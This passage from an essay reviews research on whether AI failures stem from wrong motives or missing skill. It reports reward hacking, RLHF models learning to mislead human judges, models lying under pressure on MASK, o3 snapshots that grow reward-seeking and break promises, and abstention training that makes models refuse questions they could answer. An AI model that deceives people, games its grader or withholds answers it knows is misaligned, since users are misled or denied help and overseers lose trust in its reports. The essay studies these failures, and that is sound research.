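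The argument failed in another Riverraid experiment. The researchers rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's ordinary score, which rewards destroying enemies, as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together, even though the proxy sounds like a bad one. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

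Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably catch bad proxies. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs for each agent they checked, and found that agents exploited proxies even when it was strongly positive. The correlation was also higher in agents that had completed less than 1% of their training than in fully trained ones, so an early check would have overstated how well the proxy tracked the true reward after full training.

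They also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. Each detector they reported did well on some tasks but came close to guessing on at least one.

These agents were tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained each one from scratch. The experiments therefore show what happens when a developer trains a stronger system against the same faulty score, as a developer who mistakes wrong motives for lack of skill is likely to do. They do not show what happens when an existing system with a fixed aim becomes more intelligent.

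### Learning to convince instead of learning to be right

Nobody watching the cars on the ramp would have thought the larger agents were doing well. The gap is more likely to stay hidden when people judge the work and find it hard to evaluate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a standard method of training language models.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how much approval the second model predicts. The predictions are based on human ratings, so they tend to share the ratings' weaknesses.

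The study used two tasks with answers that could be checked. The first was based on QuALITY, a set of reading questions. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second was based on APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote programs, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether each program was correct.

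The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using ratings of arguments about such passages and the other using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as humans agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between humans).

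The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes for each question, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
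|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific ratings and by 18.3 points on APPS. The researchers calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific ratings, the judges ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

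The judges checked the trained model's programs as carefully as the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

None of this requires the model to plan a deception. Suppose a share a of its answers is right, and people approve of right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. Its overall approval is then

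approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Training strengthens whatever raises approval, whichever part of the formula the improvement comes from. If half the answers are right, with t = 0.7 and f = 0.4, approval is 55%. Raising f to 0.65 brings it to 67.5% without any more right answers. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, the model would have to go from 50% right to about 92%. When a task is near the limit of a model's ability, a more convincing style may be much easier to learn than greater accuracy. Wrong answers that happened to come with a coherent argument scored better than those without, so coherent arguments became more common, including for wrong answers.

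Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward was at fault, not reinforcement learning itself. It also shows that the task-specific and programming models could have improved, though they did not.

Another of their tests fits the explanation that doesn't require the model to have a plan. Other researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a secret signal. A similar detector did no better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. One detector's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can mislead people without the internal signs that accompany deliberately planted misbehaviour.

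The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and the judges had only minutes. Experts with several hours might have done better, but people who rate answers for a company or compare chatbots on a website often spend even less time. Developers also check samples of their model's work, but this helps less when the model's mistakes have become more convincing.

This training barely improved the models' correctness, so it only partly tests what happens when a system becomes more capable. It does directly test the remedy of giving the models more practice on these tasks, with human approval as the measure. A developer who chose that remedy would have seen approval rise and might well have concluded that the practice had worked.

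### Knowing the truth and saying something else

Most tests of truthfulness can't separate a motive problem from a skill problem, because a model that knows more facts makes fewer false statements whatever its motives. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two separately. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public.

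Each example in the test uses a checkable statement, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In most examples, the model answers three neutrally worded questions about the statement, plus two indirect ones if it is a yes-or-no statement. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise, the model counts as having no belief. In a separate conversation, the model faces a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as writing publicity for an organisation that would prefer a different figure.

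A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. A model that repeats a false belief under pressure is therefore inaccurate but honest, while one that believes the right figure but gives another is accurate but dishonest. Another language model identifies what each answer asserts, and the resulting verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases.

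Ren and colleagues ran the test on 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. They also compared the results for 27 models with the amount of computation used in training. Models trained with more computation tended to know more but lie more often. Spearman's coefficient, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.87 between computation and accuracy and about −0.60 between computation and honesty.

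The second figure needs care, because the honesty score is simply the share of examples in which a model does not lie. A model with no belief can't lie, so ignorance improves its score. Two models from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, show the effect:

| Model | Accurate | Openly honest | Lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% |

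The larger model lied about three times as often as the smaller one, but it also told the truth under pressure more often. The smaller model mostly had no belief or avoided the question. Among only the examples in which a model was openly honest or lied, the gap is narrower, but the larger model still lied more often, in 68% of cases compared with 49% for the smaller.

Ren and colleagues made a similar correction across their models by removing the examples where a model had no belief. The correlation with computation became weaker but stayed negative. When they also used a stricter measure, running each prompt ten times and counting a model as lying if it lied even once, the correlation disappeared.

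MASK therefore gives good evidence that greater knowledge did not make these models more honest, and weaker evidence that it made them less honest. The leading models of early 2025 also differed from smaller ones in ways other than computation, such as how well they followed instructions. A model that follows instructions better may comply more readily with a prompt that calls for a lie.

Simple changes to disposition made the models somewhat more honest. Starting the prompt with an instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 points and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8. The instruction gave the models no new facts, so in the cases where it helped, they seem to have been able to tell the truth already. Under Leike's test, that ability would make the problem one of motive.

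### Role-play and newer models

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) objects that a language model may treat a MASK prompt as a script, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The President asks about a breach, which the agent has reason to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure. MASK counts the reply as a lie, but Gemini also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.

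Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Larger and newer models generally judged most kinds of these prompts implausible, and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researchers. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character. The researchers acknowledge that asking a model about realism may itself make it suspicious, so these answers don't show what the model detected during the original conversation.

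If larger models are better at both recognising fiction and acting, role-play could produce much of the correlation between computation and lying. MASK was designed to avoid this problem. It leaves out obviously fictional settings and placeholder names, and many of its prompts request text that someone could use to mislead others, such as a press statement. When GPT-4o was asked afterwards whether its answers had been true, its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. That doesn't rule out role-play, because a model that had been playing a role would also admit afterwards that its answer was false.

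The prompts also put strong pressure on models to lie. According to Scale Labs, which publishes a MASK leaderboard, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories directly request the falsehood, as do around half in the disinformation category. The prompt writers also tried out their prompts on particular models of the time as they wrote, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share of lies is therefore probably much higher than in ordinary use. The effect on the correlation is less clear, because the writers tested the prompts on both small and large models.

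How to judge role-play also depends on what the user wanted. If the user wanted a scene with a lying agent, the model did the job and has neither a skill problem nor a motive problem. But if a company uses the model to answer its customers and the instructions push it to hide a fault, the customers get a false answer even if the model's internal processing treats the exchange as fiction. MASK measures how readily a model says what it does not believe, and that still matters in the company's case.

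Results for newer models are mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment built on MASK, in which about 83% gave in to pressure and neither larger scale nor greater general ability guaranteed honesty. Model families differed widely, even at similar sizes and levels of accuracy. However, a forum post called *smarter models lie less* argues that more capable models now do better, citing Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, which avoided lying in 95% of examples. The post also lists reasons for doubt, including that developers may have trained their models to do well on such tests, and that a clever enough model might recognise the test and behave honestly for that reason.

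*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's 2026 project, is the most relevant recent test, though a small one. It added seven newer models to the original comparison. Accuracy still rose with computation. Most of the new models fell on or below the old downward trend in honesty, but two were far above it and were also at or near the top for accuracy.

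If these results hold up, a highly capable model need not lie under pressure. Ren and colleagues had already suspected that design decisions and fine-tuning explain the high honesty scores more than capability does. This weakens the claim that capability widens the gap, but it doesn't help a developer who relies on capability to close it.

### When capability training changes the aim

Developers add much of a model's capability through reinforcement learning, which can also change the model's aim, something the argument so far has treated as fixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a change in OpenAI's o3.

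Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work. In one example, they asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

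Such examples suggest the tendency exists, but can't show how common it is. Most of the time the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developer. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the two disagreed. They trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what each party preferred. The documents never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model could not copy the behaviour. The researchers did not simply state the disagreement in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test.

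They started with harmless choices of programming style, such as two equivalent ways of building a list. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style f and that another party, such as users, preferred the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f).

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. Using two opposed parties matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it and follow it for the users' sake.

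Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots of o3 from one run of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that the later snapshots were simply better at absorbing documents.

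The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its programming task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded with what the leaders demanded.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
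|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave the same pattern.

In the column for a grader that rewards honesty, promise-breaking fell from 24% in the early snapshot to 9% in the late one. A developer who tested honesty only when the model expected a reward for it would have seen a more honest model. They could have missed the change shown in the other column, where the model's honesty had come to depend much more on the reward.

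To check the method, the researchers applied it to models with known dispositions. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model, which is a plausible but convenient explanation.

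The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the rise was uncertain on some of them. The snapshots had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves. The results also concern reinforcement learning, and enlarging a model or giving it a search tool might not shift its aim in this way.

Even so, the finding suggests that the first premise is too simple. A developer who tries to fix a motive problem with more reinforcement learning may strengthen the wrong aim along with the skills that serve it, or introduce a wrong aim where there was none.

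This kind of aim may also be harder to repair than the one in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in a few levels fixed that aim because running right no longer earned the reward. More varied tasks do not fix a reward-seeking model, because it can work out what the grader rewards in each new task. It scores as well as an aligned model when the grader rewards what the developer wants, and better when the grader rewards something else, in which case training reinforces it.

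## What does honesty training do to a model that does not know?

A developer who mistakes a lack of knowledge for a wrong motive will usually try honesty training, which teaches the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. At best, the model says this instead of giving wrong answers, which is often useful. But in many experiments the model also withheld answers it had previously gotten right, and in some it stopped answering altogether.

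### When answering pays

Developers who train models to abstain usually give a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of (1 + λ)p − λ. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when p is above λ/(1 + λ), as with the benchmark penalties that Kalai and colleagues considered. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to classify something.

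When λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. Suppose 40% of the questions a model faces are easy and it gets 90% of them right, while the other 60% are hard and it gets 30% of them right. Answering an easy question then scores 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 on average, and answering a hard one scores 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8.

| Policy | Working | Average reward per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−1.8) | −0.84 |
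| Always abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |

The third policy follows Chow's rule. Out of 100 questions, it avoids the 42 wrong answers that the model would have given to hard questions, but it also loses 18 right ones. Even ideal abstention loses some right answers when the model can't tell which hard questions it will get right.

### How training can settle on silence

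Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored better a little more likely, rather than calculating the best policy. Suppose the model starts by answering each question with the same probability a. Its average reward is then −0.84a, which is −0.84 if it answers everything, −0.084 if it answers a tenth of the time, and −0.0084 if it answers a hundredth of the time. Answering less often always raises the reward, so a developer who plots the reward sees a curve that climbs steadily and levels off just below zero.

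To reach 0.24, the model has to learn to treat easy and hard questions differently. But the hard questions push its general tendency to answer down by 1.08 for every 0.24 that the easy ones push it up. If that tendency falls faster than the model learns to separate the two kinds, the model stops answering both. It then rarely answers an easy question, so it has little chance to learn that doing so earns reward.

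A developer can detect the problem by plotting coverage, the share of questions the model answers, beside the reward. In this example the good policy answers 40% of questions and the silent one answers none, so coverage shows which policy training is moving toward.

### Why the anchor does not hold

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, worked out when this collapse happens and how fast. They treat refusal as a single action, which the model chooses or rejects before it writes any answer. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = ln(a/(1 − a)). On a question that the model would get right with probability p, the reward pushes v by an amount proportional to

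a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ].

The part in square brackets is the average reward for answering, so training makes the model answer easy questions more often and hard ones less often. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000. Learning therefore slows almost to a stop as the model gets close to never answering.

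Researchers already knew about this slowdown. The new result concerns the anchor, a penalty that developers add to keep a model close to the original it started from. The usual anchor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's choices have moved from the old one's. Since the original answered nearly everything, one would expect the anchor to pull a silent model back. But Che and colleagues show that its pull on v is

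β × a(1 − a) × (v₀ − v),

where β is the weight that the developer gives the anchor and v₀ is the original model's log-odds of answering. The same factor a(1 − a) appears again, so the anchor weakens as refusal spreads.

In the worked example, suppose that β is 0.01 and the original model answered 88% of questions. When the model answers half of them, the push towards silence is 0.21 and the pull back towards the original model is 0.005. When it answers one in 10,000, the push is about 0.00008 and the pull about 0.00001. The pull is weaker throughout, and by the end neither force changes the model much.

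The KL penalty is also too weak to keep the model from going silent. The penalty for complete silence is β × ln(1/(1 − 0.88)), or about 0.02, while the model gains 0.74 by giving up the answers it used to give. To outweigh that gain, β would have to be about 0.35, and Che and colleagues put the usual range at 0.001 to 0.05.

The collapse depends on three conditions. First, answering everything must lose points on average, meaning the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below Chow's threshold. In the worked example, accuracy is 54% and the threshold is 75%. Second, the questions must share one readout, an internal signal of limited range that the model uses to decide whether to answer, so that training on hard questions also affects easy ones. Third, the model must be able to abstain during training. In the systems that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these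 conditions prevents the collapse. For instance, if each question had its own setting, training with a weak anchor would come close to Chow's rule.

When the conditions hold, the average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. Training ten times as long leaves about a tenth of the loss, which looks like ordinary progress. The model can eventually escape because the readout keeps learning, very slowly, to separate the questions, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the amount of separation needed.

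Che and colleagues checked this in a simulation. With λ = 4.5, the trained policy answered no questions, although the best policy would have answered 46.9% of them. With λ = 1, the threshold for answering dropped to 50%, below the simulated model's average accuracy of 55%, and the policy did not stop answering altogether.

### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues then trained a real language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on trivia questions. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the training mix, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. The threshold for answering was about 82%. The model had to begin each response with one of two markers, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

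The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Before training, the model's median probability of answering one of these was 1.000. Ten updates later it was below 0.01 in all three runs, and it kept falling. At several points the researchers also forced the model to answer each question 256 times, and it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it still had the ability but had stopped using it.

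In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, including the anchor. The median probability of answering an easy question stayed at 1.000, so the penalty for wrong answers to hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. It answered about one easy question in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 updates, and few developers would have waited that long. It then recovered, though not on every question. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65.

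This is strong evidence that the mechanism is real, but weaker evidence that it is common. Both models come from one family, the researchers built the training mix to meet their first condition, and they did not test refusals written in free text. They also discuss successes that other researchers reported with λ = 1, including *TIAR* (2026), and suggest that a threshold of only 50% and carefully chosen training questions may keep average accuracy high enough to avoid the collapse. *TIAR* is weak evidence either way, because it reports only one run of 20 updates on 656 training questions.

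Much larger models can meet the first condition too. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions with λ = 1. At its launch in 2025, at least 33 of just over 36 leading models scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models may do better on those questions, but a developer who wants to teach a model to abstain will naturally choose questions that the model often gets wrong, whatever its size.

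### Two small models and four rewards

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns r, answering pays only when p − (1 − p) > r, or

p > (1 + r)/2.

The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before training, and without that option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen got 67.5%.

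| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy above which answering pays | 2B model: right | 2B model: abstained | 4B model: right | 4B model: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

This pattern fits the first condition in Che and colleagues' theory. The 2B model's original accuracy falls below the break-even point only in the last two rows, where it abstains on most or all questions. The 4B model's accuracy stays above the break-even point in every row, though only slightly in the last.

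When the reward for declining to answer was 0, the 2B model still chose sensibly which questions to answer. It got 15 questions in 100 right and 6 wrong, so it was right on 71% of those it answered, well above its usual rate. If it had answered the same questions when the reward was 0.3, it would have scored about 0.32 per question, compared with 0.30 for answering none. A better policy than complete silence therefore probably existed, but the gain was tiny. Jha and colleagues also had only about 100 test questions, so many of the percentages in the table could be wrong by several points.

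The result also depended heavily on the model's training before reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the 2B model to say "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong, then gave it the same reinforcement learning. At a reward of 0, it abstained on 7% of questions, compared with 78% without the fine-tuning. When they instead attached "I don't know" to a random 30% of the fine-tuning questions, it abstained on 73%. The break-even accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a developer can't use it alone to predict how often a model will abstain.

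Before reinforcement learning, the 2B model almost never abstained on maths problems with free-form answers. Training with a reward of −0.25 did not change that, because training can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces.

### Why a tiny reward can have a large effect

Jha and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely.

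Suppose a group has six wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and two abstentions, each with a reward of 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If the rewards are instead 0 for a wrong answer and 0.05 for an abstention, the differences and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of 20, so the scores stay the same. When no response in the group is right, abstaining gets the same boost however slightly its reward exceeds that of a wrong answer.

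Che and colleagues found a related effect in models that have nearly stopped answering. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of λ. The model then learns to answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. A developer who chose λ = 3 wanted it to answer only above a 75% chance, so here the training also encourages answers that the rule was meant to prevent.

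*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap". Among the groups of training responses from which a model could learn anything about abstaining, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, the model is therefore pushed towards abstaining much more often than towards answering. In runs that processed 64 questions at a time, the model soon abstained on every question. All the responses in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Larger batches led to an early drop in right answers but no complete collapse.

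Gao and colleagues also compared two rewards on the same starting models. One gave 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, and the other was the usual +1, −1 and 0. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
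| Llama 3.1 8B, reward with abstention | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward for right answers only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward with abstention | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |

Abstention training removed most of the wrong answers. With λ = 1, the Llama model trained this way scores 0.23 per question, compared with 0.13 for the one rewarded only for right answers, so the training worked by that standard. But both models also gave far fewer right answers than they did under the other reward, and Qwen's share of right answers was about a third as large.

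Training on these factual questions also made Llama abstain more on other kinds of task. It abstained on 28.1% of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, up from 2.1%, and its share of right answers there fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. But on school maths problems it abstained on only 3% and did slightly better than before.

### An agent that never learned to search

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search Wikipedia for answers to hard questions, each of which required facts from several pages. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing. The researchers varied the reward for refusing, and trained both the plain model and a copy they had first fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of successful searching.

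| Reward for refusing | Plain model: right | Plain model: refused | With search examples: right | With search examples: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 0% | 99.9% | – | – |
| 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.40 | – | – | 46.9% | 33.8% |
| 0.80 | – | – | 42.6% | 44.1% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, answering gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. The first row shows that the plain model could learn to be right about half the time. It still refused, although answering at that accuracy would have given it an average reward of about 0.49 per question, nearly ten times the reward for refusing.

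This differs slightly from the case Che and colleagues analysed, because wrong answers carry no penalty and a trained agent would gain by answering everything. The likely explanation is that the plain model was bad at searching when training began. Many of its groups would have contained only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups refusals get their full boost even at 0.05. Once the model stopped trying, it could no longer learn to search.

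This experiment shows most clearly the harm of mistaking a lack of skill for a wrong motive. The plain model failed early on because it lacked a skill it could have learned, and a reward for declining stopped it from learning. The copy that already knew how to search did not collapse. It gave fewer right answers, but a larger share of its answers were right (65% with a reward of 0.20, compared with 56% with none). A developer who wants both skill and restraint may do better to teach the skill first.

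The researchers saw a milder version of the same effect when they left the reward for refusing at zero and mixed unanswerable questions into the training set. When these made up 30% of the set, the plain model refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its share of right answers fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The copy with search experience refused only 1.8%.

### When the reward makes little difference

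Abstention training does not always make a model stop answering completely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and either −0.5, 0 or 0.5 for abstaining. The models still answered from about 19% to 92% of the questions, depending on the model and question set.

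The reward for abstaining had surprisingly little effect. Raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 increases the break-even accuracy from 25% to 75%, so a model that followed Chow's rule should have answered far fewer questions. But in eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. On one set of questions, a Qwen model answered slightly more when the reward for abstaining was higher (23.2% compared with 19.5%).

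GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of this, because it cancels out the size of the reward in any group with only two kinds of response. But it can't explain all of it, because Jha and colleagues used the same method and saw abstention go from 0% to 100%. Their models were smaller and their questions were multiple choice. The developer could not have calculated in advance how often the model would abstain in either case.

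### Teaching refusal by example

Models can learn to abstain too often even when training uses no reward. In an older approach, the developer asks the model a large set of questions, keeps the answers it gets right, replaces the rest with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that this lowered the share of right answers from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions.

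The first is that nearly identical questions can get opposite labels. Suppose a model knows the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbour. It is trained to answer the first question and refuse the second, but the two produce almost the same internal activity. If nothing in that activity separates them, the model can't learn to treat them differently, so learning to refuse one means refusing both. Zhu and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of questions it was trained to refuse with those of questions it was trained to answer, and found many close matches. Their training sets also contained four refusals for every answer, which probably made the model refuse even more.

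The second cause is that the labels go out of date, because they record what the model could do before fine-tuning changed it. To measure the change, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on a small set of questions that it already answered correctly and confidently. Among exam questions on which the model had originally given the right answer a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. Some of these increases may have been small, but where they were not, the standard method would train the model to say it didn't know an answer it had just become able to give.

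Their remedy, CRaFT, removes examples of both kinds from the training set. It reduced errors, but often by making the model abstain more. Before honesty training, the Llama model answered 66.8% of the exam questions correctly and 33.1% incorrectly. After the standard method, it was right on 63.9% and wrong on 21.6%. After CRaFT, it was right on 53.3% and wrong on 9.6%. CRaFT was designed to reduce over-abstention, yet it left the model with fewer right answers than the standard method did. That may still be acceptable where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

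### What the training does not add

None of these methods gives a model the facts it lacks. A reward or a label for "I don't know" contains no information about the treaty date or the capital that the model got wrong. A reward for right answers can make a right answer more frequent only if the model already produces it some of the time.

The best measurement of this comes from Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or abstain. In the runs that graded answers against the right ones, 1.5 to 2.0 of every hundred answers to new questions changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes occurred even when answers were graded only against a record of the model's own most frequent answers. After allowing for this,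 Yue and Vance estimate that grading against the right answers corrected about one answer in a hundred.

The models did not become better at choosing when to abstain, either. Yue and Vance asked each untrained model every question 32 times and had it abstain where its answers agreed least, at the same rate as the trained model. This rule did about as well as the training. Training added no knowledge, but it let the model make the choice in one attempt instead of 32, which saves a lot of computation.

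Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a larger gain. For every hundred questions that the model answered after abstention training, about five more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But training for accuracy alone also raised the share of right answers, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, so the gain probably comes from rewarding right answers rather than abstention. Their models reasoned in writing before answering, which leaves more room to improve without learning new facts.

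Training sometimes hides knowledge that a model has. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, another language model judged the answers and rejected any that it gave less than a 98% chance of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, because it gave that answer a 96% chance. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the Llama model refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had known, including those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

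This resembles the shared readout in Che and colleagues' theory, except that the model refuses only one kind of question. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance used a less strict grader and edited its verdicts on those 12 answers by hand, changing nothing else. The model refused to give 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

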